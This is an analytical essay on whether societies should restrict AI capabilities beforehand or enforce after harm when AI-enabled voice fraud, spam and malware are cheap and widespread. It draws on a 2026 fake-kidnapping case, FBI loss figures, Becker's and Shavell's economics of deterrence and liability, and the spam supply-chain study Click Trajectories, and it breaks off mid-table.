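# Restricting capabilities beforehand or enforcing afterwards when AI misuse is cheap and distributed

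## What the choice is and why cheap misuse makes it hard

Some people use artificial intelligence (AI) to commit ordinary crimes such as phone fraud, spamming and writing malware. Governments and companies can try to prevent this by limiting what AI systems do or who can use them. They can also respond after the harm is done, by punishing the offender, closing an account or compensating the victim. Either way, they have to decide where to act, because such a crime usually passes through several lawful businesses before anyone loses money.

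In May 2026 Deborah Del Mastro, a 64-year-old Navy veteran in Martinez, California, answered a call that showed a number with her own area code. According to Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026), the caller said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and Del Mastro heard what she took for her daughter's voice, crying. She followed his orders for about five and a half hours, driving between shops in the San Francisco Bay Area and wiring $5,400 to Mexico from several of them (also reported in Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*). He finally sent her to a grocery store to collect her daughter. Her daughter wasn't there, so Del Mastro rang her and learned she had been at work the whole time. The Martinez police are investigating, and Del Mastro does not expect to get the money back. In July she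 testified at the Senate Special Committee on Aging's hearing *The AI Deception Machine* (2026).

Arshad's article doesn't name the companies involved, but the kinds of company are clear enough. The offender needed a recording of the daughter, perhaps from a video on a platform such as Instagram or TikTok. He also needed a voice-cloning tool, which could have been a commercial service or a program on his own computer. At least one telephone carrier delivered the call. Shops took Del Mastro's money, a transfer company presumably moved it, and some business in Mexico paid it out. Each is an intermediary, meaning a lawful business whose service the offender needs. None of them saw the whole scheme. The carrier had a record of a long call, and the shops had a customer who wanted to send money abroad.

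### Before or after, and at which point

An ex ante restriction limits what people can do, or who can do it, before a misuse takes place. Ex post enforcement is a penalty, lawsuit, account ban or duty to pay that follows a misuse. A cloning service that demands proof of the speaker's consent is using an ex ante restriction, while the police in Martinez are carrying out ex post enforcement. Some controls are harder to classify. A bank that holds back a suspicious transfer acts after the fraudulent phone call but before the customer loses the money. It makes sense to date a misuse from the moment the harm is done, which makes the held transfer an ex ante restriction.

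*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes misuse as a sequence of events, the Misuse Chain. It defines misuse as the intentional use of AI to cause harm, which excludes accidents and incompetence. An offender acquires a capability and commits an act, the act causes harm, and other people respond. The capability includes more than AI. Del Mastro's caller needed a convincing voice, a phone line that displayed a local number, and a way to collect cash in Mexico. The call was the act, and the harm was the loss of $5,400 and a trauma that Del Mastro still described to senators months later. The response so far has been a police inquiry and a hearing.

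A control point is a place along this chain where someone can stop, slow or trace the misuse. There are four:

- the AI model itself;
- the API, which is the interface through which customers use a model that stays on the provider's servers;
- the platform or telephone network that carries the message or call;
- the payment channel.

An offender can bypass the API altogether with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

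Where to act is a separate question from when to act, because people can act before or after the harm at every one of these points, including the model and the bank.

| Control point | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer withholds certain material from the training data | The developer withdraws a model that people have abused |
| API | The provider checks new customers against lists of known scammers | The provider closes the offender's account |
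| Platform or telephone network | A filter blocks the message or call | The platform removes a fraudulent advertisement and bans the advertiser |
| Payment channel | The bank delays a suspicious transfer | The bank reimburses the victim |

Many companies have some of these controls in name only. Arshad describes a March 2025 test in which Consumer Reports examined six popular voice-cloning products. Four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only asked users to tick a box stating that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had done more to prevent cloning without consent.

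The proposals that came out of Del Mastro's hearing fall into several cells of the table. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, lists among them a duty on phone companies to disclose where a call comes from, bank checks on large withdrawals and transfers, and faster removal of fraudulent advertisements. These controls can be combined, and controls at different times can support each other. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that an AI provider make its outputs traceable from the start, so that police with a warrant can later find the user responsible. Traceability doesn't block the misuse itself, but without it police may be unable to identify anyone to punish. A duty to reimburse victims applies after the loss, but it gives banks a reason to prevent losses beforehand.

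### Cheap and distributed

Societies mostly respond to deliberate harm after someone has acted, and Anderljung and Hazell give a good reason for this. Investigators can then know what the person did and in what context, while a developer deciding beforehand what to restrict knows much less. A question about the best way to hack a particular network may come from a criminal or from a security professional hired by the network's owner, and a model that refuses to answer it turns both away. Early restrictions therefore tend to burden many innocent users. This is a strong argument for waiting if enforcement catches enough offenders to matter, which is doubtful when misuse is cheap and distributed.

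Here, "cheap" means that each attempt takes little money or effort. In tests by the security firm McAfee, which Arshad cites, three seconds of speech were enough to clone a voice with an 85% match to the speaker. Anderljung and Hazell report that OpenAI charged a fifth of a cent for 750 words of generated text in 2023. Scripts also take little work, because offenders reuse them. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) examines 102,054 reports that the public sent to a scam-tracking website, and describes how scammers reuse a successful story on other victims or in other regions with minor changes.

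When each attempt costs little, blocking only some attempts does little to deter misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scam caller spends 50 cents on each attempt and that one attempt in a thousand brings in $5,000. Each success costs $500 and leaves a profit of $4,500. If a filter blocks half of the calls, each success costs $1,000 and still leaves a profit of $4,000, and the caller can make up for the lost successes by dialling twice as many numbers. The caller breaks even only when the filter blocks nine calls in ten.

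Misuse is "distributed" in that there are many offenders, often in a different country from their victims. The losses are also spread across many people, in amounts that are small compared with the cost of an investigation but not small to the victims. According to a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, also cited by Arshad, an estimated 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, or roughly $4,500 each. A local police force could easily spend more than that tracing one payment across a border.

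Many of these swindles are connected, however. Ma and colleagues linked reports that shared phone numbers, domains, email addresses or IP addresses, and found that over 30% of the incidents belonged to identifiable campaigns, the largest of which accounted for 3,809 incidents. The true share is probably higher, because this method misses groups that change their numbers and domains often enough. The swindlers are therefore less scattered than their attempts and victims, which gives enforcement some larger targets than the individual caller.

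A society may accept heavy restrictions on everybody to prevent a rare catastrophic misuse, such as the release of a toxin designed with AI, because even a single success may be intolerable. Some attempts at cheap misuse, however, will always succeed, and a control on it is justified if the harm it prevents outweighs the legitimate value it destroys. Anderljung and Hazell call this balance the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

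### What the loss figures can show

In the United States, the FBI collects reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, with losses up 26% from 2024. Fraud made up about 85% of the losses. The FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time. It received 22,364 of these, or 2.2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses.

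The $893 million is the total loss reported in complaints that mention AI, which is different from the cost of AI-enabled fraud. The FBI applies the label "AI Related" to any complaint that contains a reference to AI, whatever the crime. A complaint about a bogus investment in an AI company would qualify even if the swindler had written every message by hand. A victim who never suspected that a voice was artificial would not mention AI, so that complaint would not be counted. Investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million, while investment losses as a whole exceeded $8 billion. The FBI takes the difference as a demonstration that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. Many probably don't, but the difference would look the same if most investment swindlers managed without AI. Gallup's survey found a higher share, with AI or a deepfake in 12% of reported scams,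 but it also depends on what victims noticed.

Even a perfect record of AI use would not show whether a fraud would have failed without it. In Del Mastro's case, ConsumerAffairs' *That panicked call from a loved one could be AI* (2026) states that the voice was an AI-generated imitation, while Retirement Living writes that scammers had "apparently" cloned it. The more cautious wording is better, because the published evidence is a mother's recognition of a voice in distress, and a frightened parent might also mistake a sobbing stranger on a bad line for her child. Measuring how much cloning matters would require comparing the success of the same script with and without it, and complaint files contain no such comparison. If the script works nearly as well without cloning, restricting cloning tools will save little money, whereas delaying the transfer would help whether or not the voice was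 cloned.

The total is also uncertain, because many victims never report their losses. Winters (2026), in *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing*, put the true cost at between 7 and 25 times the FBI's reported $21 billion, which implies about $150 billion to more than $500 billion. Gallup's estimate of $68 billion is only about three times the FBI's figure. The two estimates are too far apart to average, but both are several times what victims report.

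### Voice fraud, spam and malware

In voice fraud, a caller impersonates someone the victim trusts and persuades the victim to pay. A bank transfer that the victim is deceived into making personally is called an authorised push payment. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) explains why banks find these payments hard to detect. The real customer logs in with the right password on the usual device, so the ordinary signs of theft are absent. The money then often moves through money mules, which are people or accounts that receive stolen funds and pass them on, and some of the people do so unknowingly. The sums vary enormously. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who sent 95,990 rupees in under an hour because a caller sounded like an acquaintance. In 2024 a finance worker at the engineering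 firm Arup paid out about $25.6 million after a video call on which every colleague was fake. The FBI's 2025 figure for calls that imitate a relative in distress is just over $5 million, and it is fully subject to the under-reporting described above.

Spam is unsolicited bulk messaging. It ranges from unwanted advertising to phishing, in which the sender poses as a legitimate organisation to obtain passwords or money. The FBI has no category for spam, but its category for phishing and spoofing drew 191,561 complaints in 2025, more than any other, with losses of $216 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. Only 803 of those complaints mentioned AI, but this is weak evidence of how often senders use it, because recipients can't easily tell whether AI wrote a well-written message. AI matters here mainly because it makes personal messages almost as cheap to produce as identical ones. Anderljung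 and Hazell describe a system from 2018 that wrote phishing tweets to suit each target. In a small experiment, it worked far faster than a human and drew a similar rate of clicks. Of the three cases, spam also has the longest record of control before the harm occurs. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it.

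Malware is software written to damage, disable or break into computers. Common kinds include programs that steal passwords and ransomware, which locks a system until the owner pays. In 2025 the FBI received 3,611 complaints about ransomware, with losses of $32 million, and 893 about other malware, with losses of $19 million. The ransomware figure is certainly too low, because it normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and repairs, and some victims report no loss. There is less evidence about AI here than in the other two cases. Sixteen ransomware complaints and 42 malware complaints mentioned AI, but a company whose files are locked seldom learns how the attacker wrote the code. In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell judged that malware from language models was often unsophisticated, though the models made it much easier to produce. The models have improved greatly since then, and in November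 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a sharp rise in attacks by people using AI.

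## Testing whether punishment after the harm can deter

Punishing a scammer seldom recovers the victim's money, so its main value is in deterring further scams. The usual starting point for judging whether it will deter them is the work of the American economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 article, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on another activity. He saw no need for a special theory of the criminal mind, because he thought that people who turn to crime have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose.

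For someone who cares only about money and has no other way to earn it, an offence pays when:

gain from the offence > chance of punishment × size of the penalty

Punishment deters when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, which is what the offence brings in after the offender's own expenses. A $10,000 penalty that falls on one offender in ten counts as $1,000, so it will not deter anybody who expects to gain $1,500. If the offender could earn money honestly in the same time, the gain has to exceed the expected penalty plus those earnings for the offence to be worthwhile.

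Governments can raise the chance of punishment, but police, prosecutors and courts cost money. Becker looked for the level of enforcement that minimizes society's total loss, and at that level some offenders still go unpunished.

### A calculation for voice fraud

In an invented example, a caller makes 10,000 calls at 5 cents each, which costs $500. Five people believe the story and pay $3,000 each, so the caller takes $15,000 and keeps $14,500. If the authorities punish one such batch of calls in every thousand, the penalty has to exceed $14.5 million to deter the caller. On average the caller runs a thousand batches for each punishment, and the penalty has to outweigh the profit on all of them.

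Higher costs or lower takings would have the same effect. At $1.50 per call, the calls would use up the $15,000. If calls still cost 5 cents but banks stopped 29 of every 30 payments, the caller would take only $500 per batch and break even.

A caller who could earn $2,000 elsewhere in the time that a batch takes will give up sooner:

| What changes | Needed if the caller has no other income | Needed if the caller could earn $2,000 elsewhere |
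|---|---|---|
| Penalty, at a 1-in-1,000 chance of punishment | More than $14.5 million | More than $12.5 million |
| Cost per call | $1.50 | $1.30 |
| Share of payments stopped | About 97% | About 83% |

The other income hardly affects the penalty, because $2,000 is small compared with the $14,500 profit. But it greatly affects the share of payments that banks must stop, because it is four times the cost of the calls.

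Automation could remove much of that difference. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, a system by Figueiredo and colleagues that connects a language model to speech synthesis and telephone equipment. In controlled experiments, ViKing extracted sensitive information from people at substantial rates. If a similar system let one person run ten batches at once, the income that person gave up for each batch would fall to $200, and banks would have to stop about 95% of the payments.

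Controls can also make punishment more effective. If banks stopped 80% of the payments, a batch would bring in $3,000 and leave a profit of $2,500, only $500 more than the caller could earn elsewhere. At the same 1-in-1,000 chance of punishment, any penalty above $500,000 would then deter the caller, compared with $12.5 million when every payment goes through.

Profits as large as those in the example probably wouldn't last. Becker points out that if fraud is a competitive business, offenders' costs, including the value of their time and of the time they can expect to spend in prison, roughly equal what victims lose. New callers would keep joining and trying the same stories on the same people, with less and less success, until the newest callers earned little more than they could elsewhere. A modest rise in costs might then make those callers quit while the most skilled continued.

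### What the calculation assumes about offenders

The caller in the example knows the odds, weighs them in money and is free to stop. Real offenders may not know the odds, and Polinsky and Shavell treat imperfect knowledge of the chance and size of punishment as an extension of the basic theory. A tenth of the penalty would deter a caller who thinks the chance is 1 in 100, while no penalty would deter one who never thinks about the police. Attitudes to risk also matter, because someone who dreads a small chance of ruin can be deterred by a smaller penalty than the arithmetic implies, while a gambler needs a larger one. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity, although the simple formula gives them equal weight.

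The threat of prison can't make scam callers quit if they are being held captive. Ma and colleagues describe a scam industry in Southeast Asia worth more than $70 billion, often with ties to centres that use forced labour. The manager is the one who weighs the risks, and may see a caller's arrest only as a need to find a replacement, so punishment deters in such a business only if it reaches the manager.

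In the example, the numbers are too far apart for these complications to matter much. Even a caller who overestimates the chance of punishment tenfold would have to expect a penalty of $1.45 million to be deterred.

### Comparing scammers, AI providers and banks

A penalty might change the behaviour of people other than the caller. AI providers and banks can take precautions against fraud, and a government can encourage them to do so by making them pay for harm they failed to prevent (liability) or by setting safety rules beforehand (regulation). *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine which is preferable: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer. The analysis concerns accidents, so it suits an AI provider or a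 bank better than a scammer, who intends the harm.

Liability has an advantage over regulation when private parties understand a risk better than the government does, because they can decide how careful to be and pay damages if they misjudge it. In one of Shavell's examples, a man chops down a tree in his backyard and hits the neighbour's garage. No authority could have known much about that tree beforehand. Regulation does better when the authority knows more, for instance that an insecticide causes cancer. In voice fraud, the private parties mostly know more. A bank knows its customers' habits, an AI provider can see what people generate on its servers, and the scammer knows the call is a fraud. If knowledge were all that mattered, it would be reasonable to wait for the harm before acting against any of the three.

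They differ in their ability to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a person with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because neither can take more than $30,000. Such a person is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm done, and so is not deterred by having to pay. If the caller in the example has $50,000 to lose and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being punished, the largest possible fine is an expected loss of only $50 per batch. It would deter the caller only if the chance of punishment were at least 29%. Prison allows a heavier penalty, but at a 1 in 1,000 chance, a ten-year sentence would have to seem as bad to the caller as losing $1.45 million in each of those years.

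A large AI company could pay the damages from many frauds, but a three-person start-up that sells cloned voices might not be able to pay for one big one. Insurance only partly solves this. If the person with $30,000 insures against the full $100,000, 70% of the premium covers losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims, so staying uninsured can be rational.

Liability does little to deter even a rich company if nobody sues it. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or may each have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Both problems protect AI providers. Deborah Del Mastro could not have told from the call she received which product, if any, had cloned her daughter's voice. A bank is much easier to find, because the victim is its customer and the transfer appears on the statement. Yet Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation which found that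 the three largest banks among the owners of Zelle, an American payment network, reimbursed victims of authorised push payment scams only 12% of the time in 2023. The banks had the money and the victims knew where to find them, which suggests that reimbursement was rare because the banks had no duty to pay.

Administrative costs also differ. Liability uses courts and investigators only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to check people who may never cause harm. However, each case against a foreign scammer is expensive. Proving that a recording came from a particular AI product may need experts, while an inspector can check in a few minutes whether the product asks for proof of consent. A disputed bank transfer is fairly cheap to examine because the bank already has a record of the amount, the time and the receiving account.

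| Determinant | Anonymous foreign scammer | AI provider | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Knows that the call is a fraud | Sees what users generate, but rarely why | Knows the customer's habits, but not what the caller said |
| Ability to pay | Little, or money out of reach abroad | Anything from very large to almost none | Large |
| Chance of facing a claim | Very low | Low, unless someone can trace the output | High, if the law gives victims a claim |
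| Administrative cost | High for each offender | High to prove the link, low to check a safeguard | Low for each disputed transfer |
| Best approach | Block the attempt, since punishment will deter few | Require basic safeguards, and add liability where outputs are traceable | Rely mainly on liability, with some basic safeguards |

A safety rule for scammers would fail for the same reasons as a fine, because a regulator enforcing it would also have to find them and make them pay. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, compares penalties with physical prevention. If the police can hardly ever catch the people who pollute a reservoir, the best method may be to fence it in. The equivalent in voice fraud is to block the call or stop the payment. Telephone carriers or banks have to do this, and they do respond to fines and lawsuits.

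### Why rules and liability usually work better together

Shavell also built a mathematical model of the choice between liability and regulation. In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of causing harm of size *h*. Society is best off when the company minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

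*x* + *p(x)* × *h*

Under liability, the company minimises something else. It has assets *y*, and it faces a lawsuit with probability *q* if it causes harm:

*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

The two expressions match only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full. A company that could cause $100,000 of harm, but has only $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, will take only as much care as it would if the harm were $30,000. The 12% reimbursement rate has a similar effect. If the losses banks reimbursed were typical in size, the banks paid about 12 cents of each dollar their customers lost to these scams, so they had little reason to prevent the rest.

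Regulation has a different weakness. The regulator in the model doesn't know how much harm each company could cause, so it must set one standard for all of them. This standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous.

Combining a rule with liability reduces both problems. The rule guarantees a minimum of care from companies that lawsuits would not deter, and liability encourages the riskier ones to do more. The minimum can then be lower than it would be without liability, which saves the safest companies some money. In Shavell's numerical example, potential harms are spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and a regulator acting alone would require each company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a suit, the best minimum falls to $70. With $70,000 and a 65% chance, it is $76. With $60,000 and a 50% chance,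 it returns to $86.12, because liability is too weak to make any company do more than the rule requires.

Combining prevention with liability is therefore best when liability is imperfect but still deters somewhat. The combination suits banks, and also AI providers with substantial assets if victims or investigators can link a cloned voice to the product that made it. Scammers with a 1-in-1,000 chance of having to repay $15,000 face an expected liability of only $15 for the whole batch of calls, so adding liability to a good system of prevention would deter them very little.

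### When companies can't predict what a court will require

Liability can fail even if the company is rich and the victims always sue. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) studies the negligence rule, under which a company pays for the harm only if a court finds that it took too little care. The company must choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will demand.

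Extra care reduces accidents and makes a court less likely to find the company at fault for those that still happen. If the company can predict the legal standard fairly well, a small extra precaution greatly reduces its chance of losing in court, so it may take more care than is worthwhile for society. When the standard is very hard to predict, the same precaution hardly changes that chance, and the company may escape payment without it, so it takes too little care. Kolstad and colleagues show that companies will also take too little care when further precautions are expensive enough or when they expect courts to be lenient enough.

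A minimum safety standard makes companies more careful in all these situations, which helps if they were taking too little care but adds to the waste if they were already taking too much. Where it helps, the minimum should generally be lower than the ideal level of care, because companies know that a court may still require more than the regulator did and so go beyond the minimum.

Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with an unclear legal standard. The standard for AI voice cloning is similarly unclear today, and it is hard to predict whether a court would accept a mere tick-box, like those Consumer Reports found, as reasonable care. A modest requirement, such as some proof of the speaker's consent, would probably help even if it fell short of the best available safeguard. For banks, a flat duty to reimburse victims avoids the question, because no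 court has to decide how careful the bank was.

Unpredictable courts can also discourage useful products. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009), some companies have safe products and others have unsafe ones, but courts sometimes confuse the two. A company with a safe product may not launch it for fear of a mistaken verdict. This is a particular loss when the product would benefit society by more than the company could earn from it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that a regulator assess products in advance and that courts reduce or cancel damages for those it has classified as safe. They think full protection from damages might be right for vaccines but not for aeroplanes.

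Shavell, by contrast, argues that obeying the rules should not protect a company from liability. Regulators can check only a limited list of precautions, and a company may take all of them while neglecting something obvious. Whether compliance should protect an AI provider depends partly on how much of the product's value goes to people who don't pay for it, and partly on how well a regulator can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. If regulators are still learning to tell the difference, reducing damages for companies that comply is less risky than eliminating them.

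### Acting before the act, after the act or after the harm

In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, Shavell (1993) classifies legal methods by the type of sanction, who enforces them and when they apply. The government can step in before an act, after the act whether or not it causes harm, or only after harm occurs. In voice fraud, it could require a carrier to block the call, punish the caller even if nobody pays, or wait to act until someone loses money.

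Penalizing a risky act itself, whether or not harm follows, helps deter people with few assets. In an example from Shavell's 2003 analysis, an act benefits someone by 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty imposed only after harm will deter this person only if he has at least 500 to lose, since 10% of 500 is 50. A penalty that is certain to follow the act will deter anyone with at least 50. For the same reason, it may be better to fine a small voice-cloning company for having no consent check than to wait for a fraud whose victims it could not compensate.

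The authorities also have more chances to catch a fraudulent caller if they can act on any call, whether or not the victim lost money. In the example above, investigators would have up to 10,000 calls to work with instead of only the five that led to a payment, although most of the calls would produce little evidence.

Anderljung and Hazell warn that acting even earlier can burden innocent people, and Shavell uses guns to illustrate a middle course. If the authorities can't tell which gun owners will threaten somebody, it may be better to punish people who brandish a gun than to stop everyone from carrying one. Cloning a voice is like carrying a gun, since the user may be an audiobook producer or someone losing the ability to speak. Demanding a ransom in a daughter's cloned voice is like brandishing one, and punishing it would burden almost no innocent people.

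### The case for waiting

Enforcing after the harm saves money because investigators examine only the cases where harm has occurred. Shavell (2012) illustrates this with restaurants in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and lowers the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of damage, so the system prevents $3,000 of expected harm and is worth installing. Checking whether a restaurant has one costs $500.

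Inspecting every restaurant costs a regulator $500 each. Under the negligence rule, a court checks only after a fire. A restaurant without sprinklers faces a 4% chance of paying $100,000, or $4,000 on average, so it will spend the $2,000 to install them. With sprinklers, the risk of a fire is 1%, so the expected cost of checking is $5 per restaurant.

Random inspections narrow the cost gap, but waiting until after the harm is still cheaper. With a fine of $100,000, the regulator has to inspect at least 2% of restaurants to make the expected fine equal to the price of the sprinklers, which costs $10 per restaurant. Under the waiting approach, a restaurant that leaves out the sprinklers raises its chance of being investigated from 1% to 4%. Restaurants comply to avoid that higher chance, so the courts pay to investigate only 1% of them.

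The saving depends on the restaurant's ability to pay. If it has only $10,000, its expected liability without sprinklers is $400, and it will not spend $2,000 to avoid that. A regulator who inspects every restaurant can get it to install them with a fine just above $2,000. Waiting until after the harm also works badly if a court can't establish who caused it, which is the main difficulty with AI providers. The traceable outputs that Anderljung and Hazell propose would help, since a court could then examine the safeguards of the one provider involved.

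Shavell also assumes that a check costs the same before and after the harm, but notes that this may not be true in practice. It usually isn't true of voice fraud. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network carries a million calls, including the 10,000 fraudulent ones, and that software screens each call for a tenth of a cent. Screening them all costs $1,000. Investigating only the five successful frauds, at $5,000 each, would cost $25,000. Screening also does harm if it blocks genuine calls, but waiting until after the fraud is no longer clearly better.

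The advantage is more likely to hold for banks. A disputed transfer comes with a complete record, while delaying every unusual payment would inconvenience many honest customers. But waiting until after the harm relies on victims to come forward, and many don't. Shavell points out that the prospect of compensation gives people a reason to report what they know, so a duty to reimburse victims would also help banks and the police discover more of the fraud that now goes unrecorded.

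## Mapping the steps of a misuse and finding the scarce one

Someone who decides to block voice fraud because punishment will deter few callers still has to choose which resource to block. If Deborah Del Mastro's caller had lost a resource he relied on, he would have had to stop until he replaced it. Replacing a cloning tool might take minutes, while replacing a person who collects cash might take much longer. The best resource to block is hard to replace and needed by few honest people.

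Finding it takes four steps:

1. List every resource the offender needs, from the first preparations to spending the money.
2. Count the suppliers of each resource and work out how much of the misuse each one serves.
3. Estimate the replacement cost, which is the money and time an offender needs to replace the resource after losing it.
4. Estimate how much legitimate use a block would hit.

### Writing the script of a crime

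Criminologists already have a method for listing the steps of a crime. *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (Cornish, 1994) borrows the idea of a script from cognitive science, where it means a person's knowledge of how a familiar event unfolds. Someone who knows the restaurant script expects to enter, wait for a table, read the menu, order, eat, pay and leave. Cornish applied the idea to crimes such as subway mugging, using a general sequence that fits many offences. The offender prepares, enters the setting, waits for the right conditions or creates them, takes the steps that lead up to the crime, commits it, deals with the aftermath and leaves.

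Investigators can use the general sequence to ask about stages that nobody has reported. Cornish notes that police who study professional car theft may learn more about how thieves disguise a stolen car than about how they steal it, because recognising the disguise helps police catch the thieves. Similarly, a victim of voice fraud can describe the call and the payment in detail but never sees the caller search for a recording or withdraw the money.

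Cornish also warns against scripts that are too general, since a joyrider and a thief who exports cars want different cars and do different things with them. Voice fraud varies just as much. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) uses a five-stage script drawn from real voice-phishing cases, in which the caller claims to be from a prosecutors' office and tells the victim that their accounts turned up at a crime scene. The caller doesn't need to clone a voice, because the victim has never heard the prosecutor speak. In a 2019 case listed in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), offenders imitated a German chief executive to rush a British energy company into paying $243,000, and the money reached Mexico through a shell company's account in Hungary. Restricting voice cloning might have prevented the fraud against the energy company, but not the one that uses the prosecutor script. Checks on cash transfers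 would have helped Del Mastro but not the energy company.

Cornish developed crime scripts to support situational crime prevention, which changes the circumstances of a crime rather than the offender's motives. Such prevention works without identifying the offender, so it also affects honest people, which is why the procedure needs its fourth step.

Cornish and Clarke (2003) classified 25 situational techniques for preventing crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* groups them under five headings: increasing the effort, increasing the risks, reducing the rewards, reducing provocations and removing excuses. A steering lock, for example, increases the effort of stealing a car. In voice fraud, a real check of the speaker's consent would increase the effort, traceable outputs would increase the risk, and a delayed transfer would reduce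 the reward. The tick-box that most of the cloning companies in the Consumer Reports test relied on mainly removes an excuse. It might restrain a user who is unsure of the rules, but it is unlikely to restrain someone who is about to fake a kidnapping.

Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, argue that the concept of a script that Cornish imported was rather unclear and is too narrow for the research now built on it. This criticism matters less for a list of resources, which can be right whether or not offenders carry a script in their heads. A more practical difficulty is that experienced offenders improvise. Cornish expects them to have alternatives ready for foreseeable obstacles, so the list should include both the resources they currently use and the substitutes for each.

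### Following a spam message to the bank

A crime script shows where someone could interrupt a crime, but not which interruption would hinder the offender most. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) measured this for spam that advertises goods.

One of their examples began on 27 October 2010, when a botnet (a network of infected computers under one operator's control) sent an email advertising Viagra. The link led to a domain name registered nine days earlier with a Russian registrar (a company that sells domain names). A machine in China directed the visitor's browser to another in Brazil, which displayed the shop, and a third in Turkey took the order. The payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the goods arrived ten days later from Chennai in India. The spammer probably ran very little of this, because most spammers at the time worked for affiliate programmes,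 which ran the shops, arranged payment and delivery, and typically paid the spammer 30–50% of each sale.

To see how many spammers shared these resources, Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010. Their software visited the domains behind 98% of the links and grouped pages that looked alike. They found 69,002 domains selling medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software, with only 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands behind them.

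The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid card for each so that the card issuer's records would identify the bank that took the payment on the shop's behalf. Thirteen banks handled the 76 orders that were authorised. The team assumed that shops in the same programme used the same bank, which was true of their own purchases with two exceptions. On that assumption, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods.

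The other resources also had some large suppliers:

| Resource | Share of the largest supplier | Alternatives in 2010–11 | Cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Almost 40% | About 900 accredited registrars for general domains | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of infected computers | From about $30 a month for a virtual server |
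| Card payments | Over 60% | Thousands of banks, but few that would knowingly take such business | Set-up fees and a wait of days or weeks |

Judged by concentration alone, the registrar NauNet would be an excellent target, because it could suspend almost 40% of the domains by itself. But spammers could easily buy new ones elsewhere. Levchenko and colleagues therefore measure the impact of an intervention by what it costs the offender:

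impact = replacement cost + revenue lost while replacing the resource

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop takes $2,400 a day through a single domain. If a new domain costs $1 and takes an hour to set up, losing the old one costs the shop $101 in fees and lost sales. If a new arrangement with a bank costs $500 and takes five days, losing the old one costs $12,500. The second loss is over a hundred times larger, mostly because of the wait. The five-day wait is realistic for the period, since the researchers found no payment company that would open an account sooner.

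They also kept ordering for four months after the main study. Many programmes still used the same banks, and most of those that had switched had chosen another bank already on the list. Levchenko and colleagues took this as evidence that suitable banks were scarce. The evidence is weaker than it may appear, because a programme under no pressure has little reason to look for a new bank. Only one new bank appeared in the later orders. Three programmes had moved to it in late January 2011, and they accounted for more than half of the spam that the team had traced to programmes. Large programmes could evidently find a new bank when they wanted one, although we can't tell from the orders how long it took. The card networks later acted on the finding, which provided a better test.

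The study is least informative about legitimate use. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse certain categories of online purchase when the seller used one of the few banks that served spammers. Most spam shops labelled their sales correctly (85% of the pharmacy purchases carried the code for drug stores), so the rule would have caught them. It would also have caught any honest online pharmacy that used one of those banks, and the researchers did not count how many did. Someone applying their method today would need that count before deciding.

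### Comparing the cost of a block with the profit on each attempt

A resource that is cheap to replace can still be worth attacking if offenders earn very little from each use. Spam is an extreme case. In the spring of 2008, seven of the researchers who later traced the banks infiltrated a botnet called Storm and changed the links in some of its spam. The new links led to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's site, where the researchers could count visitors without taking their money.

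| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
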